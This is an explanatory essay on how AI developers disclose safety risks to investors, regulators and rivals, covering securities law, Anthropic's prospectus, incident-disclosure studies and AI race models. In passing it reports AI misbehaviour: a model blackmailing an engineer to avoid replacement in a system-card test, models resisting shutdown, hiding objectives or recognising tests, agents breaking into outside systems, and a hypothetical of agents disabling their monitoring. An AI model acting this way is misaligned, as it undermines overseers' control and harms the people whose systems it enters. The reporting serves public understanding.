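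Securities law treats opinions differently from statements of fact. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, said in a share-offering document that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached it, for example that it never asked a lawyer. But a company needn't disclose one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved.

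Suppose the developer whose model helped novices in 30 of 100 trials has listed shares, and the result is material. The table shows what its position with investors would be.

| In the filing | In an annual report | In a prospectus for new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about biology | Investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) | They can sue if SEC rules required the company to disclose the result |
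| "With our content filter on, the model helped novices in 0 of 40 trials." | They can sue, but must show that the company meant to mislead them or was reckless | They can sue without showing intent |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate," when the company's senior testers had advised against release | They can sue if the company didn't believe it, or knew that leaving out the advice would mislead | They can sue over the missing advice even if the company believed what it wrote |

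In an annual report, the penalty for concealment, k, is therefore close to zero if a developer says nothing about a subject, at least where private investors are concerned, and much higher if it gives a partial account. This gives a listed developer with a bad result a reason not to raise the subject at all.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

Companies usually describe risks with words like "could" and "may". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has twice held that such a warning can mislead investors if the event it describes has already happened.

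In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors, which described such flaws as something that could happen, had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let the investors' suit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Facebook faced a similar suit because it had warned that outsiders might gain improper access to users' data when it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Ninth Circuit allowed that suit in 2023, even though the misuse had not yet hurt Facebook's business at the time of the warning. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it without a decision. Courts elsewhere have been more lenient toward companies that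 say a problem "may" happen when it already has, but most leading American AI developers are based in the Ninth Circuit.

It isn't clear how this rule applies to a safety test. If a developer with the 30-in-100 result writes that people "could" use its model to plan an attack, an investor would argue that the developer was presenting an ability it had already measured as speculation. The developer would answer that a test result is not an actual attack. The rule applies much more clearly to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. A company that afterwards wrote that its agents "could" enter other companies' systems would be describing something they had already done as a possibility.

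These rulings should make warnings more factual, but companies can easily get around them with wording that doesn't disclose how many incidents occurred or how serious they were. For example, "Our models have in the past taken, and may in the future take, unintended actions" would be true after either one minor lapse or 80 break-ins.

### Why the warnings are long and general

A company loses almost nothing by adding a paragraph of warnings, but it may be sued for leaving one out. A precise warning is riskier than a general one, because a number can be wrong at filing or out of date a month later. The SEC discourages generic risk factors, and since 2020 it has required a short summary if the risk factor section runs past 15 pages, but it sets no maximum length.

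Courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing both its probability and its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion, so a lawyer can't easily leave an AI catastrophe out of a company's risk disclosures. But shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares. They would lose the same amount in an ordinary bankruptcy as in the end of civilisation, and a company can cover both by writing that a serious incident would harm its business. A commentary published on the website The State of AI makes a similar objection, that the rules on risk factors assume the worst outcome is financial.

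Warnings about AI have spread quickly under these rules. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that many such warnings were generic.

Allmendinger and colleagues also describe how companies' cybersecurity warnings became less useful to investors. Companies that warned of cyber risks had been more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC issued guidance on cyber risk in 2011, companies began to include the warnings regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became a weaker predictor of breaches.

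### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, or about 28 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, or about 15 per cent, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

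Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also warns that a model that misbehaves inside the company could undermine its safety research or plant weaknesses in later models. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic concedes it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release.

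NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing describes a past incident. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and a few attempts succeeded. An investor could check this account against others because it includes a date, a culprit and an approximate number of targets. However, the incident is easier for Anthropic to describe because outsiders were to blame. The filing also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI acting in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

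### The prospectus and the system cards

System cards cover some of the same dangers, usually with more detail about a particular model. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned investors that models could "resist shutdown" and even resort to "blackmail" to stay in operation. Anthropic had described a test of this behaviour in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options.

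The card reports how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions, which an investor cannot learn from the word "could" in the warning. Under the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, a plaintiff might argue that "could" is misleading because a model had already behaved this way. Anthropic would have a good answer, because the warning concerns real use and the company had published the test result more than a year earlier.

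Anthropic is blunter with investors about concealment. Nolan reports that the company told them its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic admits the first problem already exists and only predicts the second, but it had already met a version of the second too. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it wrote that the model often recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that recognition, it misbehaved more in some of the tests. Specialists can learn more from that experiment than from the warning, but investors who read only the prospectus still learn the main point.

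In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It went further in its later prospectus, telling investors that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic went further in an amendment that added its third-quarter results and new text about its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It based this on internal estimates and on what it expected of future models, so the statement doesn't contradict the card for Opus 4.7. An investor would learn more from this statement than from most of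 the 93 pages, because it refers to a defined threshold and Anthropic's lawyers must have had a reason to add it that week.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) reported on 11 November that Anthropic's amended filing still gave no price, number of shares or trading date. OpenAI announced a confidential filing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but does not appear to have published a prospectus since. It must publish one at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Readers cannot compare how the two companies describe the same dangers until it does.

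### Unusual frankness or legal protection

Anthropic is one of the few companies to tell investors that its industry might end humanity. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety". This can be read as unusual honesty, and some of Anthropic's admissions support that reading. It conceded that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, when a company that wanted only to protect itself could have warned of "unintended behaviour" and left that out.

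The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He also thinks it plays down how much it would be willing to give up for safety. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that Anthropic counts harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. By his reading, the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and the loss of human skills not at all. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover the harms to everyone else.

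The two sides are partly judging different things. Anthropic is frank about the range of dangers, naming some that most companies would leave to their critics. It is less informative about their size. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, but a statement that something "could" happen is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. The length of a disclosure is poor evidence for either reading, because the law rewards long disclosures whether or not the company is sincere.

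Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. In terms of the earlier model, Anthropic is telling shareholders that c, the cost of disclosure, is real. According to the State of AI commentary, describing the danger as bluntly as some of Anthropic's staff do would have given every plaintiff a written admission, while softer wording risked contradiction by one of its alignment leads, who had spoken publicly under his own name. Under *Omnicare*, one employee's dissent would probably not make a company's opinion misleading, but a contrary view common among its senior safety staff might.

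### What listed companies file after an incident

Anthropic's prospectus is a single document from a company that has long talked about AI's dangers. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, studied what listed companies tell investors after an AI incident. They began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each of the 307, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

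| Most specific disclosure in the next 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Chincholikar and Chawla call the last two groups, a total of 300 incidents, the disclosure shadow. The general language matched both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. A company whose chatbot had encouraged self-harm could be counted among the 278 for warning that chatbots make mistakes.

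Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed involved a financial cost or a court case. Zillow, whose home-buying business relied on software to price houses, reported a financial effect of about $304 million. General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi business.

The search seems to have been thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla took 40 incidents for which they had found no disclosure, read all the relevant filings in full, and still found none. But they didn't search earnings calls, press releases or company websites, so companies may have disclosed some incidents only there.

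The study can't show that any of the 300 incidents was material, or that a company broke the law by not disclosing it. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the sample, and an incident would have to be enormous to affect either company's finances. A chatbot's cruel message to a teenager may be serious for the family without noticeably affecting the company's accounts. The study also can't show whether companies are more likely to disclose severe incidents to investors. They disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones, and with so few cases even a threefold difference would probably have gone undetected. Chincholikar and Chawla also left out incidents that the press never reported and private companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

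Allmendinger and colleagues used a larger sample and examined whether companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before an incident as well as afterwards. They drew on three databases and used two of Anthropic's Claude models to sort incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, checking samples against a human's judgement. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. Companies covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

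The two studies found different rates of general warnings, largely because Allmendinger and colleagues required a closer match between the warning and the incident. When they counted a warning about any AI harm, the share of incidents without a warning fell from 50 to 26 per cent. Both studies found that companies almost never describe the incident itself. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of incidents, and that only 1 per cent led to a change in the risk factors that referred to the incident.

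They attribute the pattern to materiality. A system failure hurts the company's own product, and people who suffer discrimination or a loss of privacy can sue. Nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate, so it rarely becomes a financial risk. To get companies to report such harms, lawmakers could require disclosure of harm to other people whether or not it costs the company anything, or make companies pay for the harm so that investors would have to care.

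*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower change, which is to extend the rule on reporting cyberattacks to AI incidents. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The change would replace some warnings with facts, though companies would still decide which incidents were material. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that facts in financial filings can change conduct, since injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records. Those records consist of counts that an inspector can check, unlike risk factors.

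### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC has no disclosure rules specific to AI, but it has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI did. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders.

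None of these cases was about safety, and the SEC does not appear to have brought one against a leading AI developer over a safety claim. But the Presto case depended on comparing a claim of automation with the company's own records, and the SEC could check a developer's claim to monitor every test session in the same way.

### One risk described to a state and to investors

A large, publicly traded AI developer has to describe the same dangers in its public reports and confidential summaries under SB 53, and again in its annual and quarterly reports to investors. Different staff may write these documents, which have different readers.

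Suppose the developer tells California in March that its agents disabled their monitoring in 12 of 1,000 internal sessions, and that it considers the risk of catastrophe low. In the same month it tells investors that its models "could evade our controls, with catastrophic consequences". Both statements may be true, since an unlikely event can have terrible consequences. But an investor who obtained the confidential summary through discovery would argue, as in the Facebook ruling, that "could" was misleading because the developer already knew of 12 cases. An official who read the investor filing might ask why the developer had told the state only that the risk was low.

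The developer can avoid the conflict by giving the same figures to everyone. But each figure then has to be correct in every document, even though the documents come out on different dates and the models keep changing. Investors and rivals would also see numbers that SB 53 allows the developer to share only with the state. The developer can much more easily agree on one broad sentence, such as "Our models sometimes act in ways we did not intend", and use it everywhere in public, because later test results are unlikely to contradict it. Where the developer is free to choose its wording, the fear of contradicting itself is therefore a reason to be equally vague in every document.

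Companies have more reason to make specific risk statements when someone has already defined what counts as an event. Anthropic's published policy defined a threshold for AI-driven progress. Once the company expected to meet that threshold soon, leaving this out of the prospectus would have been hard to defend under Section 11, and any reader could compare the two documents. Zillow and General Motors were similarly specific because their losses had to appear in their accounts. A developer whose framework uses only words like "severe" and "substantial" has no defined point that would prompt a new warning, so its lawyers can leave the old one unchanged.

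## What rival developers learn from a safety report

When a developer publishes a figure exact enough to satisfy a regulator or an investor, its competitors see it too. Competitors run similar tests on similar models, so they can tell an impressive result from an ordinary one and notice which experiments are missing. They can also copy a method, release a model sooner or loosen a safeguard in response.

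### What a competitor can take from a report

If the developer in the 30-in-100 example published everything it knew, a competitor would learn four things, some of which it could have found out anyway.

| What the competitor learns | A sentence that reveals it | Could it find out without the report? |
|---|---|---|
| How capable the model is | "The model helped novices in 30 of 100 trials." | Usually, once it can test the released model; rarely before |
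| Which methods work | "We trained the filter on 50,000 laboratory questions, and it stopped every case of help." | Rarely |
| How strict the safeguards are | "Every customer gets the filter." | Partly, by trying to get round them |
| How far the developer will go to release first | "We released the model two weeks before the last trials ended." | Rarely, unless an employee talks |

The filter recipe may be the most commercially valuable item, but it would also do the most good if everyone copied it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers give details of their training runs only to governments, but share test results, incidents and safeguards with each other and with independent experts. They admit that it is hard to draw a line between what to share and what to withhold. The best techniques for making a model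 behave as intended are both safeguards and capabilities, since a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product.

The cost of disclosure, c, includes what competitors gain from a report. The earlier example, in which the threshold for silence was t = 2c, used the same c for every result. In practice, a developer probably loses most to competitors by disclosing striking results. A model that helps novices in 30 of 100 trials, for instance, has a poor safety score partly because it knows a lot of biology. But a developer may want people to know that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous, because customers and investors pay for powerful models. Competition therefore favours silence about methods much more consistently than silence about capability.

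### From GPT-4 to Astra

In its March 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons to withhold GPT-4's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time.

OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 might push competitors to move faster and lower their safety standards, a risk it called "acceleration" in the model's system card. It had asked expert forecasters how to reduce that risk. They suggested, among other things, delaying the release by another six months and giving it less publicity than GPT-3's.

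OpenAI's reports have since become much more open about dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It said it was sharing this to be transparent with the public and with safety and security specialists. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and explained that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Competitors therefore learned what was possible about four weeks before Astra's release.

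OpenAI still says little about its methods. In August 2025 it published the size and architecture of two models, but it also let anyone download them, so users could have read those details from the files. It now most readily discloses how capable its models are, and theorists have warned that this kind of information could make a race more dangerous.

### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a competitor's safe win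 is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a competitor's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the other team could win with any level below 0.1. It would accept a 90 per cent risk of disaster, because losing is worth nothing to it. To be sure of winning, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If it were ahead by 1 or more, it could take every precaution and still win.

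In general, the winner's safety level is the size of its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. Applied to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, they give these chances of disaster:

| Range of capability and level of enmity | Teams know nothing | Each team knows only its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
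|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| From 0 to 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The paper's best-known result is that, in both cases, the danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. But real developers know much about their own models, so the last two columns matter most for a safety report. Publishing both teams' capabilities raises the danger in the first case and lowers it in the second. Teams cut their precautions when they learn that the gap between them is narrow, while a team that learns it is far ahead can take more.

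In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race in which the better performer is more likely to win but isn't sure to. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that revealing capabilities can make a race safer if the competitors turn out to be far apart in capability, or more dangerous if they turn out to be close.

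A simplified version of the model, with figures not taken from the paper, shows the size of both effects. Suppose a developer's performance is its capability multiplied by the share of precautions it skips, and its odds of winning are the ratio of its performance to its rival's, raised to a power r that measures decisiveness. With e = 1, each developer does best by taking a share of precautions equal to 1/(1 + r × its chance of losing). If the two developers are evenly matched, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent at r = 1 and 67 per cent at r = 4. If r is 4 but one developer is far enough ahead to win nine times in ten, the chance of disaster falls to 34 per cent.

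Both papers assume that every precaution slows a developer down and that there is one race with one prize. Neither assumption fits the AI industry exactly. Some safety work makes a product more reliable and therefore easier to sell. Developers also release new models every few months, so they can respond to each other's choices. If a single breakthrough gave its owner a lasting lead, the industry would be closer to the race described in the papers.

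### Disclosing safety effort

In these models, teams reveal how capable they are but choose their precautions without seeing each other's choices. A report that reveals precautions can have the opposite effect from one that reveals capability.

Suppose two teams in the Armstrong model are exactly equal and know it, and e is 0.5, so each values a safe win by the other at half a win of its own. Both drop their safety level to 0 to compete, so disaster is certain and each has an expected payoff of 0. If one team can prove that it is bound to a safety level of 0.5, the other can win with a level just below 0.5. The chance of disaster then falls from 100 to about 50 per cent. The team that bound itself loses the race, but its expected payoff rises to about 0.25, because its competitor has about an even chance of succeeding safely.

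With e = 1, the cautious team would gain nothing from this, so it would have no reason to commit itself. Even at e = 0.5, it would prefer its competitor to match its precautions, which would restore its chance of winning. The example also depends on proof, because an unproven claim such as "We take safety extremely seriously" wouldn't change what the other team does. And if the proof showed that a developer was taking fewer precautions than its competitors had assumed, those competitors might cut their own.

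By mid-2026, people in the industry were describing their situation in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said developers had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. One way out is a promise to be careful as long as others are, and developers' frameworks now include versions of that promise.

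### Promises that depend on competitors

Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both refer to competitors but put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

OpenAI added its clause on 15 April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.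 OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment under it so far. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

Suppose OpenAI wants to use the clause because a competitor has released a model that may help novices with dangerous biology. If the competitor has published "30 of 100 without our filter, 0 of 40 with it, and every customer gets the filter", OpenAI has little basis for an adjustment, because the safeguards look comparable. If the competitor has published the 30 of 100 result and said that it sells the model without a filter, that statement gives OpenAI most of the evidence it needs.

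But suppose the competitor has written only that its model "gave novices some help" and that it has "appropriate safeguards". OpenAI would then face several problems in turn:

1. It can't tell from the report whether the model is high-risk, because "some help" could mean 3 trials or 90. It could buy access and run its own trials.
2. It can't tell whether the safeguards are comparable. Its testers could try to get past the filter, but they couldn't see whether the competitor reviews suspicious conversations afterwards and bans the users.
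3. It can't show that its own relaxed safeguards would still be the stronger ones, because it doesn't know what they have to exceed.

On a strict reading of the clause, OpenAI must keep its safeguards as they are. The competitor's vague report makes the clause harder to use honestly. It also makes careless use of the clause harder to expose, because the public can't check OpenAI's claim about a competitor that published no figures. The competitor could rebut the claim by publishing them, but it had already chosen not to.

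On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this had not yet happened. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' conduct creates extra duties.

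The appendix relies on the term "highly capable", which in February meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Effect of a vague report from a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic may lack clear evidence that it is ahead, so the duty to delay may not apply |
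| There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | One vague competitor is enough to prevent the duty from applying |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | Anthropic can't tell how well the safeguard works or what it costs, so the duty may not apply |

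In all three situations, a competitor's vagueness tends to release Anthropic from a duty, whereas under a strict reading of OpenAI's clause, it keeps OpenAI's duty in place. The requirement that every competitor make a strong case is especially hard to meet. If four competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of publishing enough to convince Anthropic, the chance that all four would do so is only 41 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. It adds that such commitments can help prevent a race to the bottom to the extent that competitors "invest in legible demonstrations" of safety.

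A rival's frankness can also release Anthropic from safety duties. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Anthropic could cite that as a reason to doubt that OpenAI can make a strong argument for safety, and if OpenAI can't, Anthropic has no duty to match its safeguards. Anthropic would also be free of its duty to delay as the leader if a competitor announced that it would soon have a highly capable model. A competitor that wants Anthropic to wait therefore has some reason to hide its progress, although silence alone is unlikely to count as clear evidence that it is behind.

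Anthropic has limited these escape routes in two ways. If it decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence saying that it might pause even where none of the three situations applied, and that sentence is still in the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

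In November Anthropic did slow down without citing a competitor. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the decision. The three situations therefore don't predict everything Anthropic will do.

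Competitors can also misread how close Anthropic is to its threshold. In the same month, the outside evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Under the July policy, one way for Anthropic to reach the threshold is for AI to double the overall pace of progress. That pace has to accelerate, and progress that is merely faster than it would have been without AI doesn't count. A competitor that missed this distinction might conclude that Anthropic was almost at the threshold and speed up for no good reason.

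### Criticism, mutual tests and sharing

In the clearest public case of developers judging each other's safety reporting, researchers at two rivals criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He acknowledged that he worked for a competitor but said that competition was not his reason for speaking. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own practices, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented the results.

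Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Readers then knew that unpublished results existed, as they did with Meta's tests of Llama 4. xAI published a card in August but has not said whether the criticism prompted it or the company had been writing it all along.

In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more errors. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests, such as those for help making drugs or biological weapons.

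The exchange gave each company safety information that it could not have got from the other's system cards, but little about unreleased capabilities. In the race models, safety information is safer to share than information about capabilities. Competition still limited access. In late July, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

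Developers also share information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The public can't see what they exchange, so competitors may know about a finding that a system card leaves out. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it. That would reward developers for sharing information with competitors but wouldn't make it available to anyone outside the group.

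### Have these readings changed a release?

Some developers have taken similar precautions within months of each other, but there is little evidence that one caused the other. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, or it may have been preparing the safeguards independently. It had already written in February, in its system card for Deep Research, that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

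The closest case in 2026 followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic then said that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, The Free Press Journal reported. Any competitor could have learned from OpenAI's account what to search for in its own logs. The order of events is consistent with Anthropic having done so but doesn't prove it, and no public document shows that Anthropic changed a release because of OpenAI's report.

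OpenAI takes competitors' progress into account in general terms. Pachocki told reporters in August that the company felt an urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, but he didn't cite any competitor's report in that remark.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that other companies adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". He also says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

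This account comes from an interested party and doesn't name any of the companies or practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, which would mislead the other companies. His larger objection is that when Anthropic tries to stay at the front so that others will copy its safety work, it also pushes them to build more powerful models faster. Amodei accepts the tension and argues that the strategy works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading.

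Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as an email in which an executive cites a competitor's system card as a reason to release early or add a filter. Lawyers might obtain such an email through discovery in the current lawsuits. Anthropic's promised comparison with its competitors might show how it reads their reports, but Anthropic has to publish one only if it uses their risks to help justify its own, and it may redact confidential business information.

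## What makes a partial disclosure believable

Outsiders can't easily tell a developer that withholds part of a safety report for a good reason from one that is hiding a bad result. The developer with a good reason can try to show the difference by letting an outsider read the full text, or by saying in advance which results it will publish. Governments can reduce what developers lose by reporting honestly or increase the penalties for concealment. In the earlier model, these remedies change p, the probability that a developer holds a result, c, what it loses by disclosing the result, or k, the expected penalty for concealing it.

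### Letting an outsider read the redacted text

Suppose the developer in the 30-in-100 example blacks out a paragraph on how it trained its content filter, because rivals could copy the method. A reviewer who has read the paragraph can tell the public that it describes the training method and doesn't affect the conclusion. This kind of review lowers c, the cost of publishing. When c was 0.2, developers with scores below 0.4 stayed silent. If a trusted reviewer could vouch for a result at a c of 0.05, only developers with scores below 0.1 would stay silent.

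METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first reviewed a report this way for Anthropic in October 2025. The pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted text and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). Both sides revised their documents several times as a result, according to METR's summary of the review (2025).

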